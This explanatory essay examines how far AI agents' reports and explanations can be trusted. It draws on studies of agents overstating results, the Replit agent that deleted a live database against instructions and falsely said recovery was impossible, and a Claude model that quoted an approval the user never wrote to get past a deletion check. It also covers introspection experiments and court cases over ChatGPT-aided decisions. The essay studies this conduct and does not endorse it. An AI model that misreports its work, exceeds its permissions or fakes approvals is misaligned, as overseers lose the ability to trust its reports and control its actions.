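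Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims by these agents. In 69% of them, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. Only 13% misdescribed an action, a number or the result of a check. The sample contains only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so subtler errors may be more common than these shares suggest.

Yang and colleagues also checked a random sample of reports against the agents' records to measure how often the reports were wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for times when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used simulated customer-service tasks, in which a database shows whether the agent issued the refund or changed the booking.

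| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled work reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37% of 435 reports |
| Developers' objections that involved a misreport of the agent's own work | 23% of 16,118 episodes |
| Failed airline tasks that the agent presented as done | 45% of failures |
| Failed retail tasks that the agent presented as done | 47% of failures |
| Failed telecom tasks that the agent presented as done | 3% of failures |

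The 37% is the most useful figure for deciding whether to trust a report, but it includes claims that may have been true but went beyond the evidence. The reports come from developers who agreed to publish their sessions, almost all with Claude models in early 2026. The 23% is a share of objections, not sessions. Advani's rates look high partly because they exclude tasks that succeeded. When those are included, about one in ten airline and retail tasks ended with the agent presenting a failure as a success.

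In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this is why false claims were rare there. But the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and Advani says that more settings with independent checks are needed to establish the cause.

### Whether newer agents report more honestly

Tang and colleagues found that the rate of developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of objections that concerned misreports grew. They studied code editors and command-line agents, and the growth in that share isn't statistically significant within either group. It may largely reflect a shift towards command-line agents, whose users complain of misreports more often.

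Developers' own tests suggest that models are improving. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than the company's earlier models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing company's article, cites an earlier Anthropic system card for a larger improvement, in which the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work fell from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. A rate as high as 65.2% suggests that the test was designed to tempt models into dishonesty, so it shouldn't be compared with the 37% from ordinary work.

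Claude Fable 5.2, a still newer model, sometimes stops before finishing a long task, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. This is inconvenient, but the model may end with a list of the remaining work, so the manager at least knows what is left to do.

The problem hasn't gone away. *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes an OpenAI system card on a model that edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI says the model knew it had not.

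Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause, because developers can easily reward code that passes tests but find it harder to reward an honest report. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly speculates that models have learned to try to look as if they have done well. Either explanation would fit the pattern of models doing real work and then exaggerating what they did.

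### Checks that don't depend on the agent's word

The software that runs an agent logs every file the agent opens and every command it executes. The agent doesn't write this log, so people can use it to check the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared logs with reports and found that the reports mentioned about one in eleven actions. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

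A report can reasonably leave out most of an agent's actions, such as each file it opened, but the reader can't tell whether the missing actions matter. Reports were no less detailed in sessions that later needed human correction, so a lack of detail isn't a warning sign. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Managers may therefore get the least reliable reports when the work has changed course, which is when they most need accurate ones.

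Yang and colleagues recommend checking each important claim against the record that would settle it. The table applies this to four common claims.

| The agent's claim | What to look at | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The complete test output | Tests that skip the case in question, or output that the agent has shortened |
| "The problem is fixed" | The step that failed before, repeated | A test on a stand-in instead of the real system |
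| "The new version is live" | The version number on the live system | A healthy report from the old version |
| "I changed it everywhere" | The file history, which shows each edit | Edits to a similar page or the wrong copy |

An agent that can edit the tests can also make them easier to pass, so the manager should run important tests on a system that the agent can't change. The same approach works outside software. If an agent says it has emailed forty suppliers, the manager can count the messages in the sent folder.

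Using a second model as the checker has given mixed results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts on 99 claims with those of a human reading the same log. The human judged 63 unsupported, and the model accepted 37 of those. Advani tried five models as judges on the customer-service tasks, and none was good at telling false successes from real ones (the best AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing). They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished.

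Yang and colleagues did better with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. When they asked it to find false or unsupported claims in a report, it caught 60% of them. When it checked the report claim by claim against their list of common errors, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. They warn that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes. A manager could reasonably use such a checker to decide which records to open first, but not to replace opening them.

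### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent had written instructions in a file to make no more changes without explicit permission, according to Analytics India Magazine. It ran a database command anyway and deleted the application's live data.

When Lemkin pressed the agent, it replied that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware. In the screenshots he published, it also wrote that it had seen an empty database and assumed the command would be safe.

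The agent also falsely told Lemkin that Replit couldn't restore the database because the command had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said the rollback feature covered database changes. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

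The false account also spread. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion was irreversible. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, refers to permanent data loss.

Lemkin could test the agent's claim that recovery was impossible by trying to restore the data, but he had no such way to test whether the agent had "panicked". After a failure like this, it makes sense to try the recovery, or ask the company that hosts the data, before discussing causes with the agent. Someone who believes the data can't be recovered may spend days rebuilding it by hand, or overwrite a copy that could have been restored.

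SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That separation protects live data regardless of why an agent runs a destructive command, so Replit didn't need to know whether the agent's explanation was true.

### An approval the user never wrote

In a 2026 case inside Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to delete a job to free up computing power for an experiment, but a check blocked the deletion until the user explicitly approved it. The model satisfied the check by quoting an approval the user had never written, which began "Bypass limit for deletes please". The model had already mentioned deleting the job before the user's actual approval message arrived.

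Anthropic found the case by monitoring its internal use of the model. It reports that such attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The check was weak because it accepted the agent's own quotation as proof of what the user wanted. A better check would read the user's message directly.

### What an agent can draw on when asked why

An agent explaining a failure can use whatever remains of the session in its context, including the user's instructions, the commands it ran and the output it received. Replit's agent could correctly report that it had run a command without permission, because both the rule and the command were part of the session.

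The agent can also draw on the many apologies and accounts of accidents in its training text. People who break something important often write that they panicked. An agent could use the same word because it fits the situation, whether or not anything like panic influenced the command it ran.

Other information may be missing. Some products discard a model's earlier reasoning between turns, and the software may shorten a long session to make room for new text. The agent also lacks any outside information it hasn't looked up, such as whether the host keeps backups. The session doesn't include the internal calculations that led the agent to choose one command over another.

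Agents can also be wrong about technical causes. Yang and colleagues describe an audio program that played no sound. A second agent had suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the main agent stated as fact that this component carried no audio and caused the silence, but neither the program's records nor later tests singled out that component.

A manager will usually learn more by asking the agent which command it ran, what output it received and which instruction it was following than by asking why it acted as it did. The manager can check the first three answers against the log.

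### Experiments on self-knowledge in Claude

An agent's account of its motives would deserve more trust if models could observe their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether they can at Anthropic by inserting a known state into Claude and asking whether it noticed.

In one trial, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity for a comparison text to get a pattern that represents capitals. Lindsey added this pattern to Claude's activity in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before its own writing could have revealed it, so it must have used some internal information. Without an injection, it reported nothing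 unusual.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, and only when Lindsey injected the pattern at the right place and strength. The other models that could do it succeeded less often. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the topic. Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense" may have been embellishment. The Replit agent's explanation could similarly combine a correct statement about the command with an invented state of mind.

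Another experiment is closer to asking an agent whether it meant to do something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern representing "bread" to Claude's internal activity from before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier internal state at least sometimes when it judges whether it meant to write something. The result also shows that Claude can sincerely claim an intention it never had. Recognising one out-of-place word is much simpler than explaining why an agent ran a particular command during hours of work.

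A later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), uses a version of the injection test in which the model is told beforehand that half the trials contain no injected thought. A model that always claims to notice one would be wrong half the time.

Better self-knowledge wouldn't be enough to make explanations reliable, because an agent may give a false account even when it has the correct information. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity and found signs of "knowing fabrication", as it had with earlier models, and OpenAI's model reportedly knew that it hadn't verified the equation. The manager can't tell from a false explanation whether the agent lacked the information or had it, and in either case needs the log to find out what the agent did.

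## A chief executive's takeover plan: Krafton and ChatGPT

Logs can also show what the user was trying to do. In June 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games publisher Krafton, asked ChatGPT about a payment of up to $250 million that he wanted to avoid. Some of its answers became evidence in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. The judge, Lori Will, ruled against Krafton on 16 March 2026.

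### What Krafton had agreed to pay

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game Subnautica. According to Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, it paid $500 million at once and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's sales were high enough. Lawyers call a payment of this kind an earnout. It depended on the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline that the sellers could extend by six months:

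earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

Revenue of about $150 million would therefore earn the full amount.

The contract also let the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, run the studio and decide when to release games. They kept this control as long as any one of them still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract limited to serious misconduct such as fraud, intentional dishonesty or a felony. An expert witness described the right to run the studio as the sellers' main protection, because Krafton could otherwise reduce the earnout by delaying a game.

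### From a warning to a takeover

By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release Subnautica 2 in August through early access, in which players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case, while Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase and feared paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". At a review in late May, some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready. One of their colleagues wrote privately that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. Kim began to consider dismissing the three managers.

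On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that the earnout would very probably still be due if the studio met its sales target, even if he dismissed the three managers for cause. She added that dismissals could expose Krafton to "lawsuit and reputation risk". Kim then consulted ChatGPT, whose output described the earnout as "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that this was "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". Moments later, she sent him the clause that gave the managers control of the studio.

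Kim kept asking ChatGPT, which suggested a task force. He set one up, called Project X, to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if there was no deal, ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. Will found that Krafton followed most of the document's recommendations over the next month.

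| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Repeat in public that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message on the studio's website, which falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Took control of the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for its games, so that it couldn't release Subnautica 2 |
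| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a formal letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |
| Combine hard and soft approaches | Negotiated over the earnout while it kept control of the Steam account |
| Offer key staff incentives to stay | The opinion gives no example |

The negotiations stalled. On 27 June Yoon wrote to Kim, "It might actually be easier to just do a takeover." Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent all three managers dismissal letters on 1 July.

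### Reasons that changed in court

The only reason the letters gave was that the three intended to release Subnautica 2 too early. Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later. Krafton repeated this reason in its formal answer to the lawsuit, but then dropped it and argued instead that the founders had secretly abandoned their jobs and that all three managers had downloaded large amounts of company data.

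Both arguments had some basis in fact. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on studio work, mainly on a possible Subnautica film, and McGuire had moved to projects on the social effects of games. But they had told Krafton about these changes, and its finance team had processed their pay cuts from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The managers had also downloaded many files, 99,902 in McGuire's case. The judge called the downloads wrong but found that the managers were trying to protect the studio's work during a hostile takeover, kept the files confidential and returned them. Neither the new roles nor the downloads amounted to intentional dishonesty, so Krafton had no cause for the dismissals.

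Delaware law also limits how far an employer can change its reasons for a dismissal. Krafton had known about the founders' new roles before it dismissed them, so it couldn't cite those roles for the first time in court. It learned of the downloads afterwards, and could rely on them only if they would have led to dismissal on their own. The judge didn't believe they would have.

Will concluded that Krafton wanted to avoid the earnout and "went searching for a pretext", a stated reason that hides the real one. Someone who gives a pretext knows the real reason, but a model explaining why it rejected a CV may have no access to the real reason. The court also had evidence that is rarely available for a model's decision. It could compare the dismissal letters with private messages in which Kim complained about the cost and Park told him that the game wasn't in such bad shape.

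Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger write in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, an analysis from the law firm Mayer Brown, that the court expressly relied on the ChatGPT exchanges to establish pretext. But the court also cited many messages between colleagues, and Krafton would probably have lost even without the ChatGPT exchanges. Krafton's motive mattered mostly for deciding whether it would really have dismissed the managers over the downloads, and had no bearing on whether they had been intentionally dishonest.

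### The remedy and the settlement

The judge reinstated Gill with full control over the release of Subnautica 2, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam, and barred it from using the studio's board to obstruct him. She didn't reinstate the founders, because they had already left the running of the studio to Gill. She also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026. A second stage of the case was to decide whether Krafton owed damages.

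That stage never produced a ruling. Gill and the founders took Krafton back to court over its announcement of the early-access release (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*). The game came out in May 2026 and sold four million copies in five days. On 1 July Krafton disclosed that the sellers had withdrawn the lawsuit under a settlement, but it did not disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*, a Korean news report). No higher court appears to have reviewed the March ruling.

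Krafton eventually agreed to pay the bonuses that Kim had tried to avoid. *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that the company will pay them in three annual instalments and that Gill is leaving. All current employees will receive a bonus, not only those who worked at the studio when Krafton bought it. Reports differ on the total. A Taiwanese report, *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕* (楊, 2026), gives the original $250 million, while according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 devs win*, the team will get "significantly more" than previously planned.

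### Why the unwelcome answer was sound

The contract supports ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. Each resignation among the three managers would lower the revenue used in the formula by $1 million. At $3.12 per dollar of revenue, even three resignations would reduce the payment by less than $9.4 million. Park had told Kim that dismissing the managers would not cancel the rest, and nothing in the court's account of the contract suggests otherwise.

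The "No-Deal" strategy was consistent with this answer because it addressed a different question. Kim had first wanted to know whether Krafton could cancel the earnout, and then asked what it could do if the sellers refused a deal. The earnout depended on sales before a deadline, and those sales depended on when the game came out, so Krafton could shrink the payment without cancelling it by taking control of the release. The court left open whether this was Krafton's main purpose, but it would explain why a plan about publishing rights appealed to Kim, who wanted to avoid the earnout.

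The strategy was still poor advice. The contract guaranteed the three managers control over releases, so locking them out of Steam gave them a strong claim against Krafton. Park had given Kim the relevant clause, but nobody outside the conversation knows whether Kim showed it to ChatGPT.

Claude sometimes gives in when users argue with its relationship advice, but the surviving evidence doesn't show ChatGPT taking back its answer about the earnout. Kim could set that answer aside by asking for something else. This can happen in any long conversation, because a model can respond sensibly to each request without reconsidering whether the user's goal is realistic. A user who has received an unwelcome answer can paste it into the later request and ask whether the new plan avoids the problem. For Kim, the useful question was whether Krafton could take over publishing without breaching the contract.

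### Trust in the model or support for a wish

The opinion shows that Kim had involved the legal department by the end of May. After ChatGPT gave him a discouraging answer, he asked Park to contact the department again, and it later wrote the letter of demands to the founders. Some accounts still make ChatGPT sound like Kim's only adviser. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, writes that Kim bypassed his own legal team.

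Kim heard the same bad news from a colleague and from ChatGPT and acted on neither warning, which is hard to describe as trust in the model. He had also begun to consider dismissals before the ChatGPT exchanges that the court describes. A caption in Gioino's article says ChatGPT told the company to oust Gill, but the strategy summary quoted in the opinion doesn't recommend dismissing anyone.

ChatGPT still seems to have influenced how Krafton pursued Kim's goal. It suggested the task force, the company's actions closely matched its list, and Kim proposed having it draft the message to fans. Kim testified that he used ChatGPT "like Google Search", according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*, but that comparison understates its role, since ChatGPT wrote a strategy for his particular dispute. Kim most likely already wanted to avoid the payment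 and used ChatGPT to find ways of doing it. He still relied on it too much, because Park's warning and the control clause gave him good grounds to reject the plan.

ChatGPT also gave Kim reasons to give others. It advised Krafton to keep saying that it was protecting quality and fans' trust, and the dismissal letters said that an August release would damage the game's reputation. This argument probably didn't originate with ChatGPT, because Krafton executives had already called the game unready in May. But ChatGPT helped turn it into a public position, which could be useful to Krafton whether or not Kim believed it.

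### What the deleted chats might have shown

Krafton at first denied that Kim had consulted ChatGPT about the earnout. At trial, Kim admitted consulting it and deleting some of the relevant chats, including the one with the "difficult to cancel" answer. He said he deleted them because he had learned that OpenAI could use company information for training, according to GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he actually searched on ChatGPT for faster answers*. The studio's lawyers said he had kept other chats from the same period. If those also contained company information, his explanation is less convincing. Will recorded the deletion in a footnote and imposed no penalty for it.

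The court knew about the "difficult to cancel" answer only because Kim had repeated it in his message to Park. He wrote that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. This may be loose wording, or it may mean that ChatGPT's earlier answers were more encouraging, in which case they may have helped to raise Kim's hopes before it gave the sound answer.

The missing chats might also have shown how Kim worded his requests, what reasons ChatGPT gave for its answer, and whether it warned him about breaching the contract. The surviving summary recommends seeking outside advice and preparing a legal defence, evidently in anticipation of a dispute, but a warning about the contract would have been more useful. Without Kim's prompts, nobody can test whether a neutral description of the contract would have led to different advice. Even complete logs wouldn't show what he would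 have done without ChatGPT. A consultant might have given him a similar plan, or his own staff might have talked him out of it.

### Prompts as evidence of the user's reasons

Courts often let people keep confidential exchanges with their lawyers out of evidence, a protection called privilege. Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT were not privileged because the advice didn't come through a lawyer, according to *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a note on the case by the law firm Sidley. Dhanawade and colleagues warn that people may have to hand over their AI chats in a lawsuit, and that deleting them can make matters worse. They add that the ruling set no new legal standard for AI and that this area of law is still developing.

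The risk extends beyond chief executives. Suppose an employee asks for parental leave, and the next day her manager asks a chatbot for performance reasons to dismiss her. The chatbot lists two missed deadlines, both real, and the manager copies them into a dismissal letter. Everything in the letter is true, but the prompt shows that the manager wanted to dismiss her before looking for reasons. The log is strong evidence of why the manager asked for reasons, though it may not reveal why the model chose those two.

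A court can also draw the wrong conclusions from a user's prompts. People ask about options they later reject, and someone who sensibly asks a model for the best case against their own view will leave a record of arguments they never accepted. The model's words are not the user's own, either. ChatGPT, not Kim, came up with the phrase "pressure and leverage package". The plan was convincing evidence against Krafton because Kim had passed it to a colleague and the company then carried out most of it.

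## Cancelled humanities grants and their one-line ChatGPT rationales

Krafton's chief executive deleted some of his chats, so the court saw only part of what ChatGPT had told him. A lawsuit over cancelled government grants produced a much fuller record. In March 2025 a US official began asking ChatGPT the same short question about more than a thousand grants and copied its reasons into a list of grants to cancel. The prompt, many of the replies and the testimony of the people who used them are now public.

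The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for books, archives, museum exhibitions and similar work. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual writers sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

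### Who chose the grants

In January 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad label for efforts to include people from groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office in 2021 as high, medium or low for promoting DEI and a few related subjects, or "N/A" if it was unrelated.

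In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before. The law puts NEH's chairperson in charge of its grants, and Michael McDonald was the acting chairperson at the time. But McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh decided which grants to cancel.

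Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by the side that won, gives the numbers.

| Grants awarded under Biden | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated N/A by staff, then put through ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked "DEI" on the combined list | 1,057 |
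| Not marked "DEI" by staff or ChatGPT | about 400 |
| Spared in the end | about 40 |

The 1,057 grants include both those for which ChatGPT answered yes and those that staff had already flagged. If the 400 unmarked grants were all among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered yes for roughly 760 of the 1,162, or about two-thirds. NEH staff had found no connection to DEI in any of those 760.

### What the prompt asked

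For each grant, Fox pasted a short description from the staff's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation.

"Relate at all" is very broad. Staff had judged whether grants promoted DEI, and Trump's order directed agencies to identify funding that provided or advanced it. A history of a segregated town relates to DEI in some sense without promoting it. ChatGPT could therefore correctly answer yes by naming one connection to DEI, but that answer wouldn't show whether the order covered the grant.

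Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT could therefore use a different meaning for each grant, and readers had no standard for checking its reasons. One grant description called a planned exhibition at a whaling museum "inclusive." ChatGPT answered yes, and its stated reason was that an inclusive experience was in line with DEI principles, so that one word may have been enough.

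The descriptions were also short, and they were the only information ChatGPT had about the projects. They gave the subject but not how the scholar planned to treat it. ChatGPT's reasons were mostly paraphrases of the description with a verdict added. Fox and Cavanaugh hadn't read the applications either.

The staff had used four ratings, but ChatGPT had to choose between two answers and give its choice first. Once it had written "Yes.", the explanation had to fit that verdict. McMahon doesn't say which model Fox used. A model that wrote a reasoning trace before answering could have weighed both sides, but Fox asked for only the verdict and a one-line explanation.

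A limit of 120 characters allows about twenty words, enough for one reason for the answer and none against it. ChatGPT didn't always keep to the limit. Its reply about a history of plastics ran to nearly 180 characters, but the reason it gave was no better.

### Plastics, Uyghurs and veterans

"How the City Became Plastic" was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American city officials to rewrite building codes and waste programmes in its favour between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes. The explanation ended with "#DEI".

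That is a fair summary of the project, but it doesn't show any connection to DEI. Someone checking each statement against the description would find nothing false. The only mistake is treating the summary as support for the answer, and that is easy to miss in a spreadsheet with a thousand rows.

Another grant supported a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, including surveillance, detention and restrictions on their language and religion. ChatGPT classified it as DEI, McMahon suggests, because it concerned an ethnic and religious group under threat. That answer is defensible if "relate at all" covers any work about a minority. But the study was about a foreign government's conduct, which US administrations of both parties had condemned, including Trump's first. ChatGPT would probably have answered no if the definition had limited DEI to American programmes, or to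 policies on hiring and admissions.

McMahon also compares two grants about veterans. One was for discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes on the grounds that the project would recognise their contributions. The other brought together veterans, serving soldiers and a West Texas community to read war literature. ChatGPT answered no on the grounds that "[t]his initiative focuses on veterans", which could also be said of the first project.

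The pair resembles a counterfactual test, and McMahon concludes that ethnicity made the difference. This is very likely right, although the projects also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would change only the words "Chinese American" in the first description.

In the hiring experiments, models left race and gender out of their stated reasons even when these had affected the decision. ChatGPT's rationales for the grants mentioned them openly, in hundreds of cases by McMahon's count. For example, it classified a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans as DEI, giving as its reason that the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". The difference probably comes from the prompts. The hiring researchers had told models not to discriminate, while Fox's question made a person's race or sex seem relevant. The rationales then became evidence against the government because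 they recorded a criterion that the Constitution forbids.

### From the spreadsheet to the cancellation letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". The verdicts were in another column, headed "Yes / No DEI?". That heading left out the words "relate at all", so a grant only slightly connected to DEI looked like a DEI grant.

Fox sent the lists to McDonald without telling him that a model had written the rationales. McDonald testified that he didn't know this and didn't consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel. The omission matters because a person who believes a colleague wrote a reason will usually assume the colleague looked at the case.

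On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several did not support the DEI label. One project would have digitised old books with movable paper flaps so that readers could use the flaps on screen. ChatGPT had written that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

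The rationales helped McDonald find mistakes, partly because they were so poor and partly because he knew the field. But his email also acknowledged that the decision belonged to Fox and Cavanaugh, and they rejected his recommendation. Neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

The people who lost their grants received different reasons. Fox sent them letters, over McDonald's typed name, stating that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The letter reproduced in the opinion mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so its recipient could not have known there was a one-line rationale to dispute.

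ChatGPT's answers may also have had little effect on which grants were cancelled. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes meant cancellation. But he and Fox also cancelled about nine in ten of the grants without a DEI label, presuming that anything awarded under Biden was wasteful unless it suited the new administration. If ChatGPT had answered no for the history of plastics, the project would probably still have lost its money. McMahon writes that DEI was the only basis for cancelling the 1,057 labelled grants, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to clear out Biden-era grants in general. For many projects, the rationale may have been only a written justification for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

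### Whether ChatGPT wrote what Fox wanted

McMahon suggests that the rationales were weak because ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for reasons to label grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy "the user's perceived demand". This would be a form of sycophancy. The judge writes that it "would hardly be surprising", and cites the lack of reasoning in the replies as support, but nobody tested this inference for the case.

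ChatGPT may not have been guessing what Fox wanted. His prompt asked for a factual answer and did not mention cancelling anything. ChatGPT could have detected a pattern in his requests only if he sent them in one conversation or had a memory feature switched on, and the opinion doesn't say whether either was true. If the estimate above is right, ChatGPT also answered no for some 400 grants, which it would not have done if it were tailoring its answers to please him. A low bar and an undefined term could produce the same weak reasons without any such guess.

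McMahon also refers to ChatGPT's tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. Hallucination describes these examples less well. The rationale for the plastics grant, for instance, contained no made-up details about the project.

Researchers could check the idea with little effort, because the American Council of Learned Societies has made the spreadsheet of DOGE's review available. They could start by asking the reverse question in a new conversation for each grant: "Is the following entirely unrelated to DEI?" If the model's answers depend only on the description, it should answer no wherever it answered yes to Fox's version. Suppose it originally answered yes for 65 of 100 descriptions, and now answers yes to the reversed question for 20 of those 65. Either the wording affected those 20 answers or they vary by chance. Researchers could tell which by repeating both versions.

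A reversal would not show why the wording mattered. The model might tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, or the term "DEI" might be so vague that either answer is defensible. To find out which, the researchers could repeat both versions of the question with a definition of DEI. If the contradictions disappear and the model consistently answers no for the plastics grant, the missing definition was the main problem.

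The most direct way to test for perceived demand would be to state the demand in the prompt. Half of the requests could add that the user hopes to find DEI grants to cancel, and the other half that the user hopes to show the grants have nothing to do with DEI. If yes answers are much more common in the first half, the model is responding to what the user wants. We still wouldn't know whether ChatGPT had guessed Fox's purpose from a prompt that didn't state it. The version he used in 2025 may also no longer be available, and a newer model could behave differently.

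### Who answers for the model's reasons

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by their viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this and compared it to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and classifications that officials adopt in an official action are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

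The opinion draws a parallel with lawyers whom courts have punished for citing cases that a chatbot invented. In both situations, someone with a duty to check a model's text put it into an official document under a human name. The lawyers could also have blamed the software, but most accepted their punishment.

Fox had also made the government's argument harder by agreeing with ChatGPT's rationales under oath. He testified that the documentary about the massacre was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race", and he defended the label on a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust in similar terms. For these grants, Fox himself held the view stated in the rationale, whether or not he had formed it before ChatGPT produced it.

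The principle seems right, because if officials could disown a model's reasons, they could avoid responsibility for a bad decision by not reading them. The principle also means that nobody has to prove what happened inside ChatGPT. The court needed to know what Fox asked, what he received and what he did with it, and the spreadsheets contained all of this.

McMahon held the government responsible as an institution. She declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. The order awarded no damages and did not require immediate payment of the grants. OpenAI was not a party to the case.

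### Reasons supplied after the decision

American courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on when it acted. They will not uphold the decision on reasons that its officials or lawyers come up with later, known as post hoc rationalisations. This stops an agency from acting first and then looking for a defence that works.

The rule helped reveal the ChatGPT prompt. The government first gave the court a record of 27 documents, none of which explained how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. In December 2025 McMahon held that a court can't review an agency's reasoning without the material the agency used, and ordered the government to produce the rest. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which were the first to describe the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

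The same rule should exclude explanations a model writes after the fact. If an agency being sued over a cancelled grant asked a chatbot to explain the cancellation, the chatbot could write a sensible answer about priorities and budgets. That answer would be no better evidence of the agency's reasons than one its lawyers wrote.

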